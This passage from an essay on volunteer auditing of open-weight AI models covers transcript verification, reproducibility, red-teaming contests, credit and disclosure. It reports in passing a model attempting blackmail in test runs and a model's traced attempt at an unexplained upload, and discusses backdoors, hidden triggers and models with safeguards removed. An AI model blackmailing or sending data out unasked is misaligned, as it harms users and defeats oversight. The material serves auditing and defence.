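GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* puts the historical error rate of its older test at about 1.5% when the computer reported no serious problem and around 50% when it did. The project therefore ran every test twice, usually about eight years apart. The software shifted the starting value by a random amount each time, so a bug was very unlikely to produce the same wrong answer twice. In 2018 GIMPS adopted a check by Robert Gerbicz that catches nearly all hardware errors during the run and makes results more than 99.999% reliable, but the project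 still had to double-check for bugs and forged results.

In 2020 GIMPS added proofs based on a method by Krzysztof Pietrzak. Suppose a volunteer claims that squaring *x* a total of *T* times gives *y*. The volunteer also supplies the halfway value *m*, which splits the claim in two: *T*/2 squarings turn *x* into *m*, and another *T*/2 turn *m* into *y*. A random number *r* combines the two halves into one claim:

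*xʳ* × *m*, squared *T*/2 times, gives *mʳ* × *y*

If either half is false, the combined claim is almost certainly false, so the checker needs to test only the combined claim, which covers half as many squarings as the original. After seven rounds of halving, 1/128 of the squarings remain. GIMPS says that checking a proof is over 100 times faster than a standard double-check and that nobody can fake a proof.

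The method relies on exact whole-number arithmetic and one simple operation repeated many times. A language model's calculations involve rounding and many different operations, so auditors can't use the same shortcut.

### What another person can confirm

If an auditor records the input and settings, anyone with the same weights can check a claim that a model does something. Records of past runs can't establish that a model never does something, because that claim covers every possible input. Nobody knows how to write a proof about everything a large language model might do, although mathematicians can prove statements about infinitely many numbers and computers can check those proofs.

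| Finding | How another person can check it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this harmful answer | Replay the recorded prompt and answer on the same weights | How often it happens |
| The model can break into this test network | Replay the transcript, then run its commands on a fresh copy of the network | Whether it can break into others |
| Some layers have unusually large weights | Measure them in the file | Whether they do any harm |
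| The model attempts blackmail in 22% of runs | Run the test again with new seeds | The rate on other prompts |
| One model lies less often than another | Take new samples from both | Which is more honest in other situations |
| The model has no backdoor | Search further, without ever being able to confirm it | Every untested input |

A record that others can check may still not show why a model acted as it did. For instance, Cohere's traces from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next show that the model attempted an upload, but not why.

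Checking a reported rate requires fresh samples, because replaying 100 published runs confirms only that those runs are genuine, and the auditor may have chosen them from a larger set. If a behaviour's true rate is 10%, someone who does 20 batches of 100 runs and publishes only the worst batch will typically report about 16%. Organisers can prevent this by assigning the seeds in advance.

A new sample will rarely give exactly the same rate, so the checker has to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would explain:

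standard error of the difference = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two measured rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs. If an auditor finds blackmail in 22 of 100 runs and a checker finds it in 14 of 100, the standard error is about 5.4 percentage points. The 8-point gap is only 1.5 standard errors, so the two results are compatible. With 1,000 runs each, the same gap would be almost five standard errors and would need an explanation.

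Organisers can also check a random sample of the transcripts behind a clean result, but the sample must be large if very few transcripts are fake. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) shows that if somebody has tampered with *m* of *N* items, the number of random checks must grow in proportion to *N* ÷ *m*. If 10,000 of 100,000 transcripts are fake, about 30 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten are fake, the same chance requires roughly 26,000 checks, and those ten might be the ones in which the model misbehaved.

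### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

Even an honest checker with the right weights may get a different answer, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. A graphics card adds up thousands of numbers at each step, in an order that depends on the card, the software and how many prompts it is processing at once. As with quantisation, the differences are tiny but can change which token comes next when two are nearly tied.

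This happens even with random sampling turned off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. In September 2025, Thinking Machines traced most of the variation to batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. The company wrote "batch-invariant" routines that do the additions in the same order regardless of the batch, and got 1,000 identical answers from Qwen3-8B. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting slowdown at about 61.5% at first, and about 34% after the developers of SGLang, another serving program, improved the software.

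Other measurements of how much reproducibility slows a model vary widely. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant versions of three common operations took roughly two to six times as long as the standard ones, and that matrix multiplication could take up to 36 times as long. It proposes padding batches to a fixed shape instead, since most standard routines give a prompt the same result wherever it sits in a batch of that shape. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for reproducible output cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%, because every other request had to use the slower routines too. It proposes generating text at full speed, rechecking only the requests that need reproducibility, and redoing the text where the check fails. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay, using its own routines on one family of Nvidia cards with a fixed set of software. These studies used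 different baselines, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but reproducibility seems to cause much less slowdown when the hardware and software are fixed.

A mode labelled "deterministic" may also not be fully deterministic. *Vosti* (2026) varied the batch size and the way servers split up and reuse prompts, and found mismatches in both vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode. It also introduces a system built to avoid them.

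Volunteers can avoid much of the problem by running important prompts one at a time, with the same software on the same type of card. BOINC has a similar option, called homogeneous redundancy, which sends copies of a job only to computers that are similar enough to give identical results. For calculations where small errors stay small, BOINC projects can accept results that are close enough. That doesn't work for generated text, because one changed token can change the rest of the answer.

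### Checking a transcript without regenerating it

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by running the recorded answer through the checker's model instead of generating a new one. At each token, the checker compares the recorded choice with the one the model would make given the recorded text up to that point. Across different hardware, more than 98% of the choices usually match. If the model had to write the answer again, a 98% match rate would mean that a 100-token answer had only about a 13% chance of being identical (0.98¹⁰⁰). Checking is also faster than writing, often by three to five times, because the model can process all the recorded tokens together.

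Their method, Token-DiFR, also uses the seed. Most serving programs pick each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total:

total for a token = model's score + temperature × random number from the seed

Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness affects the choice. With the same seed, the checker gets the same random numbers and can calculate

divergence = total for the checker's top token − total for the recorded token

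The divergence is zero when the tokens match and usually small when rounding has reversed a near-tie. A sentence typed into the transcript by hand would probably produce large values. So would a long answer generated with the wrong seed, which makes it hard to pass off a hand-picked run as the one the organisers assigned.

In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the method could tell a 4-bit copy from the 16-bit original almost perfectly within 300 tokens in the best case. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory with fewer bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method did worst on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, when the researchers allowed for different types of graphics card. In that setting, the basic method failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, but combining the scores differently worked better.

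Generating the text takes no extra computation, but the checker needs hardware that can run the model, which is easy to get for a 27-billion-parameter model but expensive for Kimi K3. A variant, Activation-DiFR, can detect a 4-bit copy from two tokens by comparing compressed activations. However, the person who generates the text has to save those activations, and they don't show that the model chose the words, because a cheat could write any text, run it through the correct model and submit genuine activations.

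Cryptographic proofs would let a checker confirm an output without running the model, but they are still far too slow for most uses. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take a month to prove, while a gaming graphics card could generate it in about 15 seconds. Another option is secure hardware that signs a statement of which program it ran, but the checker then has to trust the hardware's maker.

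### Substituted and altered copies

A hosting company may serve a cheaper or badly configured copy of a model under the original's name. Karvonen and colleagues report that when Moonshot compared hosts of its earlier model Kimi K2, some were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version in how they called software tools. Gao and colleagues (2025) compared text samples from 31 hosted Llama models with samples from Meta's original weights and found statistical differences in 11. Even if such differences are accidental, an audit of one of those services could reach the wrong conclusion about the original model.

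Auditors can check a host by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random noise, and replaying the answers on their own copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues did this with several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. This check covers only the requests that auditors sample, so a host could still treat other requests differently.

Researchers can compare checksums to confirm that they downloaded the same weights. But a checksum of the weights doesn't cover the serving program, the sampling settings or the chat template, which turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. A mistake in any of these can look like a fault in the model.

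Another gap in verification arises when people run quantised copies made by someone other than the developer. The developer can sign the original weights, and the person who made the copy can sign the new file, but neither signature proves that the copy was made from the original. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to rebuild the files exactly. By comparison, independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

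The obstacle is mostly poor record-keeping. In a trial with four of the repositories, the published information was not enough to rebuild any of the main 4-bit files. Liu and Tsai then supplied two missing details: how the software rounds when it multiplies and adds in one step, and which precision it uses for each part of the model. With these, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors. An exact match shows that nobody tampered with the file during quantisation, but it can't reveal a backdoor in the original weights, including one designed to appear only after quantisation.

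### Reflection 70B

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and called it the best open-weight model in the world. Outsiders tested the public weights within days and could not reproduce the announced scores. Artificial Analysis found that the model scored lower than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

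Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload and gave some testers access to a private hosted version. That version did better, but the testers couldn't inspect what was running on the server. Users then reported signs that the service was passing their prompts to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied this. In October he published an account of what had happened, with new results that fell short of some of the original scores. He said a bug in the testing code had inflated two of the original scores.

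Researchers could quickly refute the claim about the released model because its weights were public. The claim about the private version was much harder to settle because no outsider could match that version's answers to a particular set of weights.

### The Qwen3.8-27B defect claim

A dispute over Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026 shows how outsiders can confirm part of a claim without proving the rest. Shortly after Alibaba released the model, a user called LuffyTheFox posted in a discussion on Qwen's Hugging Face page that eight of the model's layers contained weights on the wrong scale. The user blamed this defect for the model's habit of thinking too long, citing 137 tokens of reasoning about whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

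Other users replied that 137 tokens was very little and suggested that the chat template or the reasoning setting might be the cause. One posted that Claude and a Google model had judged the claim a hoax, partly because the layers in question supposedly had no such component. Another user checked the layer numbers and showed that they had one. LuffyTheFox had not published the method, and one commenter reported spending $300 on Anthropic's Fable model to work it out from that user's earlier releases.

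At least two other people then found the anomaly. A user called FGDumitru flagged an overlapping set of layers with a different method. In *Qwen3.8 27B BF16 SSMFIX*, another user, redashes, found the same eight layers, whose weights were spread about 1.5 to 2 times as widely as the median for layers of that type. The matching correction factors, which redashes also presented as confirmation, are weak evidence because the released version had adopted LuffyTheFox's factors.

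It is much less clear that the anomaly does any harm. Layers can differ in scale for good reasons, so redashes scaled down the weights in those eight layers and compared the altered model with the original. The first version of the write-up reported a gain of 0.42 points on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, and said this proved the fix worked. A later version, on FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B BF16 SSMFIX* page, withdrew that result. Long answers had caused errors, and the AI judge had given the lowest score to about a fifth of the turns. In a corrected run, the altered model scored 0.19 points lower than the original. It also scored 1.8 percentage points lower on a Chinese knowledge test, but gained 6 to 8 points on a measure of how closely its answers matched truthful reference answers.

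None of the valid tests measured overthinking, because redashes ran them all with the model's reasoning turned off. A simpler explanation for the overthinking is the model's default reasoning setting, "xhigh", which is the most thorough of three (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*). At that setting, the model used 22,276 reasoning tokens and took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle, while with reasoning off it took just over two minutes and drew a worse picture. LuffyTheFox argued that lower settings only hide the defect, but offered no controlled comparison.

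The missing experiment would take few resources. Someone could give the original and altered models the same few hundred questions at each reasoning setting, then compare the length and accuracy of their answers. Testing a third copy, with eight other layers scaled down by the same amounts, would show whether any change came from correcting the anomaly or just from shrinking some weights.

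## Dividing the work and giving credit

The missing experiment on Qwen3.8-27B would take few resources, but nobody had the job of running it. Whoever ran it would probably get little credit, especially if the unusual weights turned out to be harmless. A volunteer network needs a way to assign jobs like this, keep track of them and reward the people who finish them. Scientists and mathematicians have organised large groups of strangers in several ways, and the choice depends mainly on how easily one person can check another's work.

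### How four projects split a problem

Galaxy Zoo gave every volunteer the same kind of task. The website picked each galaxy and stored the votes, so volunteers didn't have to know what anyone else was doing, and their work was still useful if they left after ten minutes. The drawback is that volunteers mostly answer questions the organisers have already thought of.

The first Polymath project had no fixed tasks. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about patterns that must appear in large grids. People posted ideas as comments, including half-formed and wrong ones, and others built on them. According to Gowers and Nielsen's *Massively collaborative mathematics* (2009), 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments in 37 days, by which time Gowers was confident that they had solved the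 main problem. Open discussion suits a problem that nobody yet knows how to divide, but somebody has to read the whole discussion. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) points out that Polymath depended on human moderators to review and combine the contributions, which would not work for millions of separate results.

The Busy Beaver Challenge, which Tristan Stérin started in 2022, was about Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. The aim was to prove that every five-state machine that starts on a blank tape either stops within 47,176,870 steps or runs for ever. Contributors had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. They wrote programs called deciders, each of which could settle the question for a whole family of machines, and the website showed how many machines were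 left.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, report that about 400 people have posted in the project's chat and about 100 are active each month. Most have no academic post, and some have never given their real names. At first, the project accepted a decider only after someone else had independently reproduced it with matching results and someone had written a proof that it was correct. Two earlier attempts show why it needed this rule, since other people could not easily check their claims. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that left only 43 machines undecided, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code. In 2008 Joachim Hertel claimed to have only 100 left, but as far as Blanchard and colleagues know, he released neither his program nor the 900 proofs he had done by hand.

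In spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a proof of the whole result in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proof built on deciders that other people had written over two years, and it made the old checking rule unnecessary. A reader who trusts Coq now has to check only a 121-line file that states the theorem, without having to trust hundreds of strangers. Most of the group had thought that checking the full list of machines in Coq would take too much work and computing power, so a committee handing out tasks would probably never have assigned the job.

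The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao launched in September 2024, used computer-checked proofs from the start. It took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as *x* × *y* = *y* × *x*, and asked for every ordered pair whether the first law implies the other. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. A brute-force search through small examples settled about 62% of them in 165 hours of processor time, while the hardest single question took months and more than 4,000 lines of proof. Newcomers could therefore start with something easy. The project handled each task in five steps:

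1. An organiser posts the task on a public board.
2. A contributor claims it with a comment, and software stops anyone else from claiming it at the same time.
3. The contributor submits a proof written for Lean, a proof checker similar to Coq, or gives the task back.
4. Software checks the proof, and a maintainer reviews the submission.
5. If it passes, it joins the shared collection and the board shows the task as finished.

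In an earlier project Tao had tracked the claims by hand, which took a lot of time. Automation freed the maintainers from this, but they still had to welcome newcomers, write tasks, repair scripts and check that each formal statement meant what its author intended, which Lean can't do. Bolan and colleagues advise other projects to set up a team of maintainers before launch, because some early design choices in their own project were hard to undo.

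| Project | People | Time | How results came together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | More than 100,000 | Opened in 2007, first results in 2008 | Votes | 893,212 galaxies sorted by shape |
| First Polymath project | 27 main commenters | 37 days in 2009 | Discussion and human editing | New proof of a known theorem |
| Busy Beaver Challenge | About 400 in the chat | 2022 to 2024 | Independent reproduction, then a Coq proof | Exact step limit for five-state machines |
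| Equational Theories Project | More than 50 | September 2024 to April 2025 | Lean proofs | All 22,028,942 questions settled |

Mathematicians can build on strangers' proofs once Lean has checked them. AI audits have no equivalent of Lean, but the closest substitute is a transcript that others can replay, which lets auditors build on each other's work in much the same way. They still need several readers to judge what a transcript means, as in Galaxy Zoo, and open discussion to work out what to look for, as in Polymath.

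An audit also has no natural end, because nobody can count the behaviours that a model might have. The mathematicians could count the questions they had not answered. Auditors can keep a list of planned tests instead.

### A small core does most of the work

*Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) studied seven projects that opened in 2010 on Zooniverse, the website that grew out of Galaxy Zoo. In the first 180 days, 100,386 participants gave 129,540 hours, worth about $1.55 million at a student research assistant's wage of $12 an hour. On average, 73% of a project's participants never came back after their first day, and they did 15% of the work. The most active tenth of participants did 79% of the work, or about 34 times as much per person as the rest ((79 ÷ 10) ÷ (21 ÷ 90)).

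This limits the benefit of having many people. If volunteers have different habits of judgement, pooling their work averages those habits out, but much less so when a few people do most of it. Statisticians can express this as

effective contributors = 1 ÷ (sum of everyone's squared share of the work)

A thousand people who all do the same amount of work count as 1,000. If 100 of them do 79% of the work and the other 900 do the rest, the sum of the squared shares is 100 × 0.0079² + 900 × 0.00023² ≈ 0.0063, and its inverse is about 159. The real figure would be lower, since people within each group also do unequal amounts. Organisers can limit the problem by capping how many judgements one person can make on the same question.

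Relying on a small core has advantages too. Sauermann and Franzoni found that the most active tenth took 14% less time per item on average, and that they had become faster with practice rather than starting out faster, so training them is worthwhile. But an audit with 100 core members might have only five who can read a model's activations, and it could stall if two of those five lost interest. If an AI company hired them, the group would lose some of its independence as well as much of its skill.

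Occasional volunteers are still useful for ideas, because one good suggestion from someone who stays for half an hour can start a search that others carry out.

Volunteers' effort was greatest when a project opened and then declined, apart from jumps after publicity such as an article in *Time*. People who joined in the first week gave a third of all the hours in the 180 days. That pattern suits the first search of a new model, when early results are most valuable, but it leaves few people for later repeat tests. AI developers behave similarly. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that Hugging Face users gather around a model when it comes out and soon move on to newer ones, and a finding that 1% of the models there account for 99% of downloads. Volunteers who choose their own models will probably crowd around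 the same few new releases.

The Zooniverse figures come from unpaid projects in which people mostly sorted images or transcribed records, so the exact percentages may not apply to audits. The general pattern probably still applies, since Sauermann and Franzoni also cite studies of the puzzle games Foldit and Phylo, where very few players made most of the progress.

### Nearly 6,000 people test gpt-oss-20b

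The main test of mass participation in AI auditing began on 5 August 2025, when OpenAI released its gpt-oss models and invited the public to find new safety problems in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. Many people could run the model at home because it needs only 16 GB of memory. More than 5,900 people signed up and the final ranking had over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) by MCML, a German machine-learning centre whose researchers took part.

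The contest lasted three weeks and offered ten prizes of $50,000. The rules in Sculley, Marks and Howard's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025) allowed each team up to five findings. Teams could use any method, including reading the model's activations, as long as they did not retrain the model or otherwise alter its weights. This kept the contest focused on the released model but ruled out fine-tuning as a way to expose hidden behaviours.

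Every team had to submit a structured file of prompts and outputs for each finding, and a report on how it had searched. A notebook that reran the tests was optional. Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on five scales: severity, how many people it could harm, novelty, reproducibility and insight into method. A finding that nobody could reproduce scored 0 for reproducibility, a fully scripted run with clear instructions scored 5, and a program that demonstrated the problem automatically across variations scored 10. These definitions are sensible, and other audits could copy them. But reproducibility was only one of the five scales, and it should arguably have been a condition of entry.

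Three of the seven judges worked at OpenAI. The others included researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. If 600 teams had each submitted five findings, the schedule would have given the judges 16 days to assess 3,000 findings. Each judge would have had to assess about 27 a day, even with only one judge per finding. Checking a single claim properly can take hours, so expert time was probably much scarcer than volunteers.

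Some of the entries were clearly good. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, Durner, who received an honourable mention, describes the October workshop where fifteen teams presented their work. Durner singles out a project that supplied working code, used the model's activations to explain why the model failed, and found the same weakness in OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. That project showed much more than an ordinary list of bad answers would have.

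The overall quality is harder to judge. The rules, OpenAI's announcement and the entrants' accounts do not say how many findings were duplicates, what share the judges could reproduce, or how many problems OpenAI later fixed. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI promised a report and a public set of tests based on validated findings, which would be more useful to other auditors than the ranking.

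There were probably many duplicates, because teams kept their findings private until the deadline and couldn't see what others had already found. Duplicates waste effort, but counting them can help estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If two groups search independently,

estimated total flaws = flaws group A found × flaws group B found ÷ flaws both found

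Suppose one group finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 20 are the same. The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150. Together they have found 90, so about 60 remain. The true total is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws first. Even so, counting duplicates before discarding them gives an organiser one of the few clues to how many flaws everybody missed.

### Giving judges something to check against

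A year earlier, at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in a version of Ai2's OLMo that ran with a separate filter (McGregor et al., 2024, *To Err is AI*). A panel representing the developer decided whether each report showed a need to change the model's documentation, and paid for the reports that did.

This standard gave the judges something fixed to compare a report with. If the documentation claims that a filter blocks a certain kind of request, a participant can run many prompts to show how often the filter fails. But participants can't prove a developer wrong if the developer claims nothing about the model. Participants could submit through a simple web page or through Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes Inspect's automated testing as a huge advantage for those willing to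 use it.

Judging is easier still when somebody has planted the flaws. In 2025, the European Space Agency ran a three-month contest with 45 small models that predict spacecraft data, each with one hidden trigger. Participants had to reconstruct the triggers, and a program scored their answers. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,396 people entered and 230 of them, in 217 teams, submitted an answer. The prizes totaled $1,000. OpenAI offered 500 times as much and attracted about three times as many teams. The contests differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of money, but clear goals and instant scores seem to attract people even when the prizes are small.

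Participants knew that every model had a trigger and how long the trigger was, so their job was easier than a real auditor's. Before a real audit, organisers could still use a contest like this to find out which volunteers are good at searching.

### What each kind of credit rewards

Projects have shared authorship in several ways. A 2011 paper on the structure of a viral enzyme listed two teams of Foldit players, the Contenders Group and the Void Crushers Group, as authors. The first Polymath project published its proof under a single invented name, D.H.J. Polymath. The Busy Beaver paper names the whole collaboration as an author. It also lists its main contributors alphabetically, some under pseudonyms, and describes who did what.

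That account matters more for an audit than for a proof. Bolan and colleagues explain that mathematicians who sign a paper conventionally share responsibility for all of it. Lean made this reasonable for a group of 34 authors who could not check everything. But someone who has read 200 transcripts for an audit can't vouch for its hacking tests. An itemised list lets contributors take responsibility only for their own part and shows readers whom to ask about it.

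Naming a discovery after its finder rewards people for noticing something odd. In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, spotted a strange glowing cloud in a Galaxy Zoo image, and astronomers now call it Hanny's Voorwerp, after the Dutch word for "object". Other volunteers collected small green galaxies they called green peas, and these turned out to be a new class of galaxy. Neither discovery was part of the assigned task. An audit should likewise give people labelling transcripts somewhere to report anything else that looks strange.

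Public logs give people credit for work that finds nothing. GIMPS credits volunteers for the computing they do, whether or not a number turns out to be prime, and has a separate ranking for people who double-check results. Almost all of its tests are negative, so it could hardly operate if it credited only discoveries. But such logs measure quantity, which can encourage people to choose easy tasks.

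| Credit | What it rewards | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|
| Group authorship | Taking part in a shared result | Who did what, unless the paper lists it |
| Named discovery | Curiosity and luck | Everyone who looked and found nothing unusual |
| Prizes | Striking new failures, well presented | Replication, negative results and maintenance |
| Public logs | Steady work, including null results | Difficulty and original ideas |

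The gpt-oss contest shows how prizes bias the work. An exact repeat of a known problem scored 0 for novelty, so teams had little reason to check each other's work. A team that searched carefully and found nothing had nothing to submit, although users would have learned something about the model from its result. The judges could give extra credit for good code, which encouraged teams to build tools, but only during the contest. Nobody could win $50,000 for keeping the tests working when the next model came out. With ten winners among more than 600 entries, over 98% of the teams got no money.

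Companies and researchers can still gain from the publicity. Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, used its place among the ten winners to promote its products. Such promotion is legitimate, but the chance of publicity gives entrants another reason to prefer a dramatic failure to a dull confirmation.

### A proposal for auditing one release

The plan below borrows from these projects but has not been tried as a whole. Suppose a developer releases a 27-billion-parameter model and 1,000 people sign up to audit it. If they behave like Zooniverse volunteers, about 270 will return after the first day, and roughly 100 will do most of the work.

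The organisers first publish a coverage table listing what the group plans to test and what it has finished. The numbers here are invented.

| Question | Planned | Finished | Repeated by someone else | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse harmful requests in English? | 2,000 runs | 2,000 | 200 | Refuses 91% |
| Does it refuse them in Swahili? | 2,000 runs | 150 | 0 | Too few runs |
| Does it make unrequested network connections? | 300,000 runs | 210,000 | 21,000 | None seen; rate probably below 1 in 70,000 |
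| Does it behave differently late in long conversations? | 1,000 runs | 0 | 0 | Untested |
| Does fine-tuning expose any of 20 suspected behaviours? | 20 suspicions | 12 | 3 | One needs further work |

The empty and half-finished rows are as important as the others, because without them readers might assume the group had tested everything. They also help move volunteers away from the popular questions. The table can't list what nobody has thought of, and its wording will influence what people find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and simulated 22,500 attempts to make models misbehave. They found that changing the instructions affected how often the attempts succeeded, and they argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. The group should therefore publish its instructions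 with its results and keep an open forum for questions that fit none of the rows.

The work then divides according to how much time and skill people have:

- **Occasional volunteers** read transcripts in ten-minute batches, or suggest a situation to test from their own language or job.
- **People with suitable graphics cards** run batches of prompts with seeds that the organisers have assigned.
- **Core members** claim longer jobs, such as fine-tuning tests or following up a strange result. AI agents can help them search.
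- **Maintainers**, who should be paid, write tasks, answer newcomers, repair the test scripts and update the table.
- **Vetted specialists** handle questions about weapons in private.

Claims on longer jobs should expire. Even among the most persistent Zooniverse volunteers, the average gap between visits grew from about five days to eight over the first seven visits. It would be reasonable to offer a job to someone else after two weeks without an update.

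Organisers also assign the replications, since few people volunteer for them. Every worrying finding and one in ten clean batches go to another contributor, chosen at random, who receives the prompts and settings but not the original result. With 1,000 clean batches and 30 worrying ones, this adds 130 repeats, or about 13% more work. For open-ended searches, two groups can explore the same area for the first week without seeing each other's findings, and the overlap gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed. After that week, they share everything that is safe to share.

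A contributor who finds nothing earns credit if the task was in the table before the search began, the contributor hands over complete transcripts, and the same search finds flaws in a model organism that the organisers have mixed in. The last condition separates a careful search from a lazy one. The final report names whoever repeated a finding beside whoever made it, and also lists completed null searches with their authors' names.

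A sponsor with a $500,000 budget like OpenAI's could divide it by type of work instead of into ten equal prizes. For example, $150,000 could go to new findings, $125,000 to 500 replications at $250 each, $75,000 to completed searches that found nothing, and $100,000 to maintainers. Paying for replications and null results would attract some people who only want the money, but they would have to get past the random checks and the planted flaws.

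The most serious objection to this plan is that it could become too rigid. The Busy Beaver Challenge was chaotic enough to overwhelm many newcomers, but it accepted work in any programming language. Its decisive proof came from someone doing what most of the group considered impractical. The remaining $50,000 should therefore go to useful work not listed in the table.

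## From a finding to a response

A confirmed finding can protect people only once it reaches someone who can act on it. Computer-security researchers use coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor confirms it and prepares a fix, and users install the update. Meanwhile, the researcher keeps the details confidential, usually for 90 days (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). When a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can contact them all. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). With open-weight models, the process fails at the last step because many copies are never updated.

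### Why a fix reaches only some copies

A software patch often replaces a few faulty lines and leaves the rest of the program alone. A flaw in a language model rarely sits in one place, so the developer usually has to train the model further, which can change other behaviour too. Businesses then have to test the new version as if it were a new model. Some will keep the old one because they have fine-tuned it and would have to repeat that work.

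Suppose 70% of a model's use goes through hosting companies that all switch to a corrected version, and a quarter of the people running their own copies also switch. The flawed version still accounts for 0.30 × 0.75 = 22.5% of use. The correction prevents most of the harm if the flaw is a habit of giving bad medical advice, but very little if it is an ability to help with cyberattacks, because attackers will choose to keep the old copy.

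Other responses remain possible, and the best one depends on the finding.

| Finding | Useful responses after release |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Defenders prepare for new attacks; the developer tests the next model more strictly before releasing it |
| Suspected backdoor | Hosts post a warning; businesses switch models or cut off network access |
| Accidental harmful behaviour | The developer corrects the next version; businesses add a filter or stop using the model for that task |
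| Weak refusals | Hosting services add a filter, which does nothing about private copies |

Businesses can usually act fastest. After Cohere's report on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a company could keep using the model and block its outgoing connections without waiting for an explanation of the upload attempt. Companies can also add a separate filter, such as Mistral's small open-weight Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

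A developer can allow more time to act on outside findings by releasing the next model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Most volunteers would not be vetted partners, but they could run black-box tests during the second stage, when a serious finding could still delay the release of the weights.

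### Models made from the flawed one

Anyone can modify an open-weight model and upload the result, and a flaw in the original may pass into hundreds of these derivatives. Fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves most of what a model has learned in place, but it can also introduce new problems. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless training data weakened a model's safeguards without anyone intending it.

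Many people remove the safeguards on purpose. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. Better refusals in the developer's next release don't change these copies.

Auditors therefore have to rerun the test on each derivative, because a finding about the original model may or may not apply to it. This can be cheap. To check 50 derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter model for a behaviour that appears in 1% of responses, a group needs about 300 runs of each. At 1,000 tokens per run, that is 15 million tokens, or about 56 hours on an RTX 4090. Renting the card would cost roughly $27, plus the time to download the files.

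Finding the derivatives and their makers may be harder. People who upload a modified model don't always say what they made it from. Researchers have developed ways to infer a model's ancestry and to map public collections of models, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a determined person can defeat some of these methods. Restrictions on use also tend to disappear when somebody uploads a modified copy. A host could show a warning about the original on the page of every known derivative, so auditors wouldn't have to contact hundreds of hobbyists one at a time.

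### The private report and the reply

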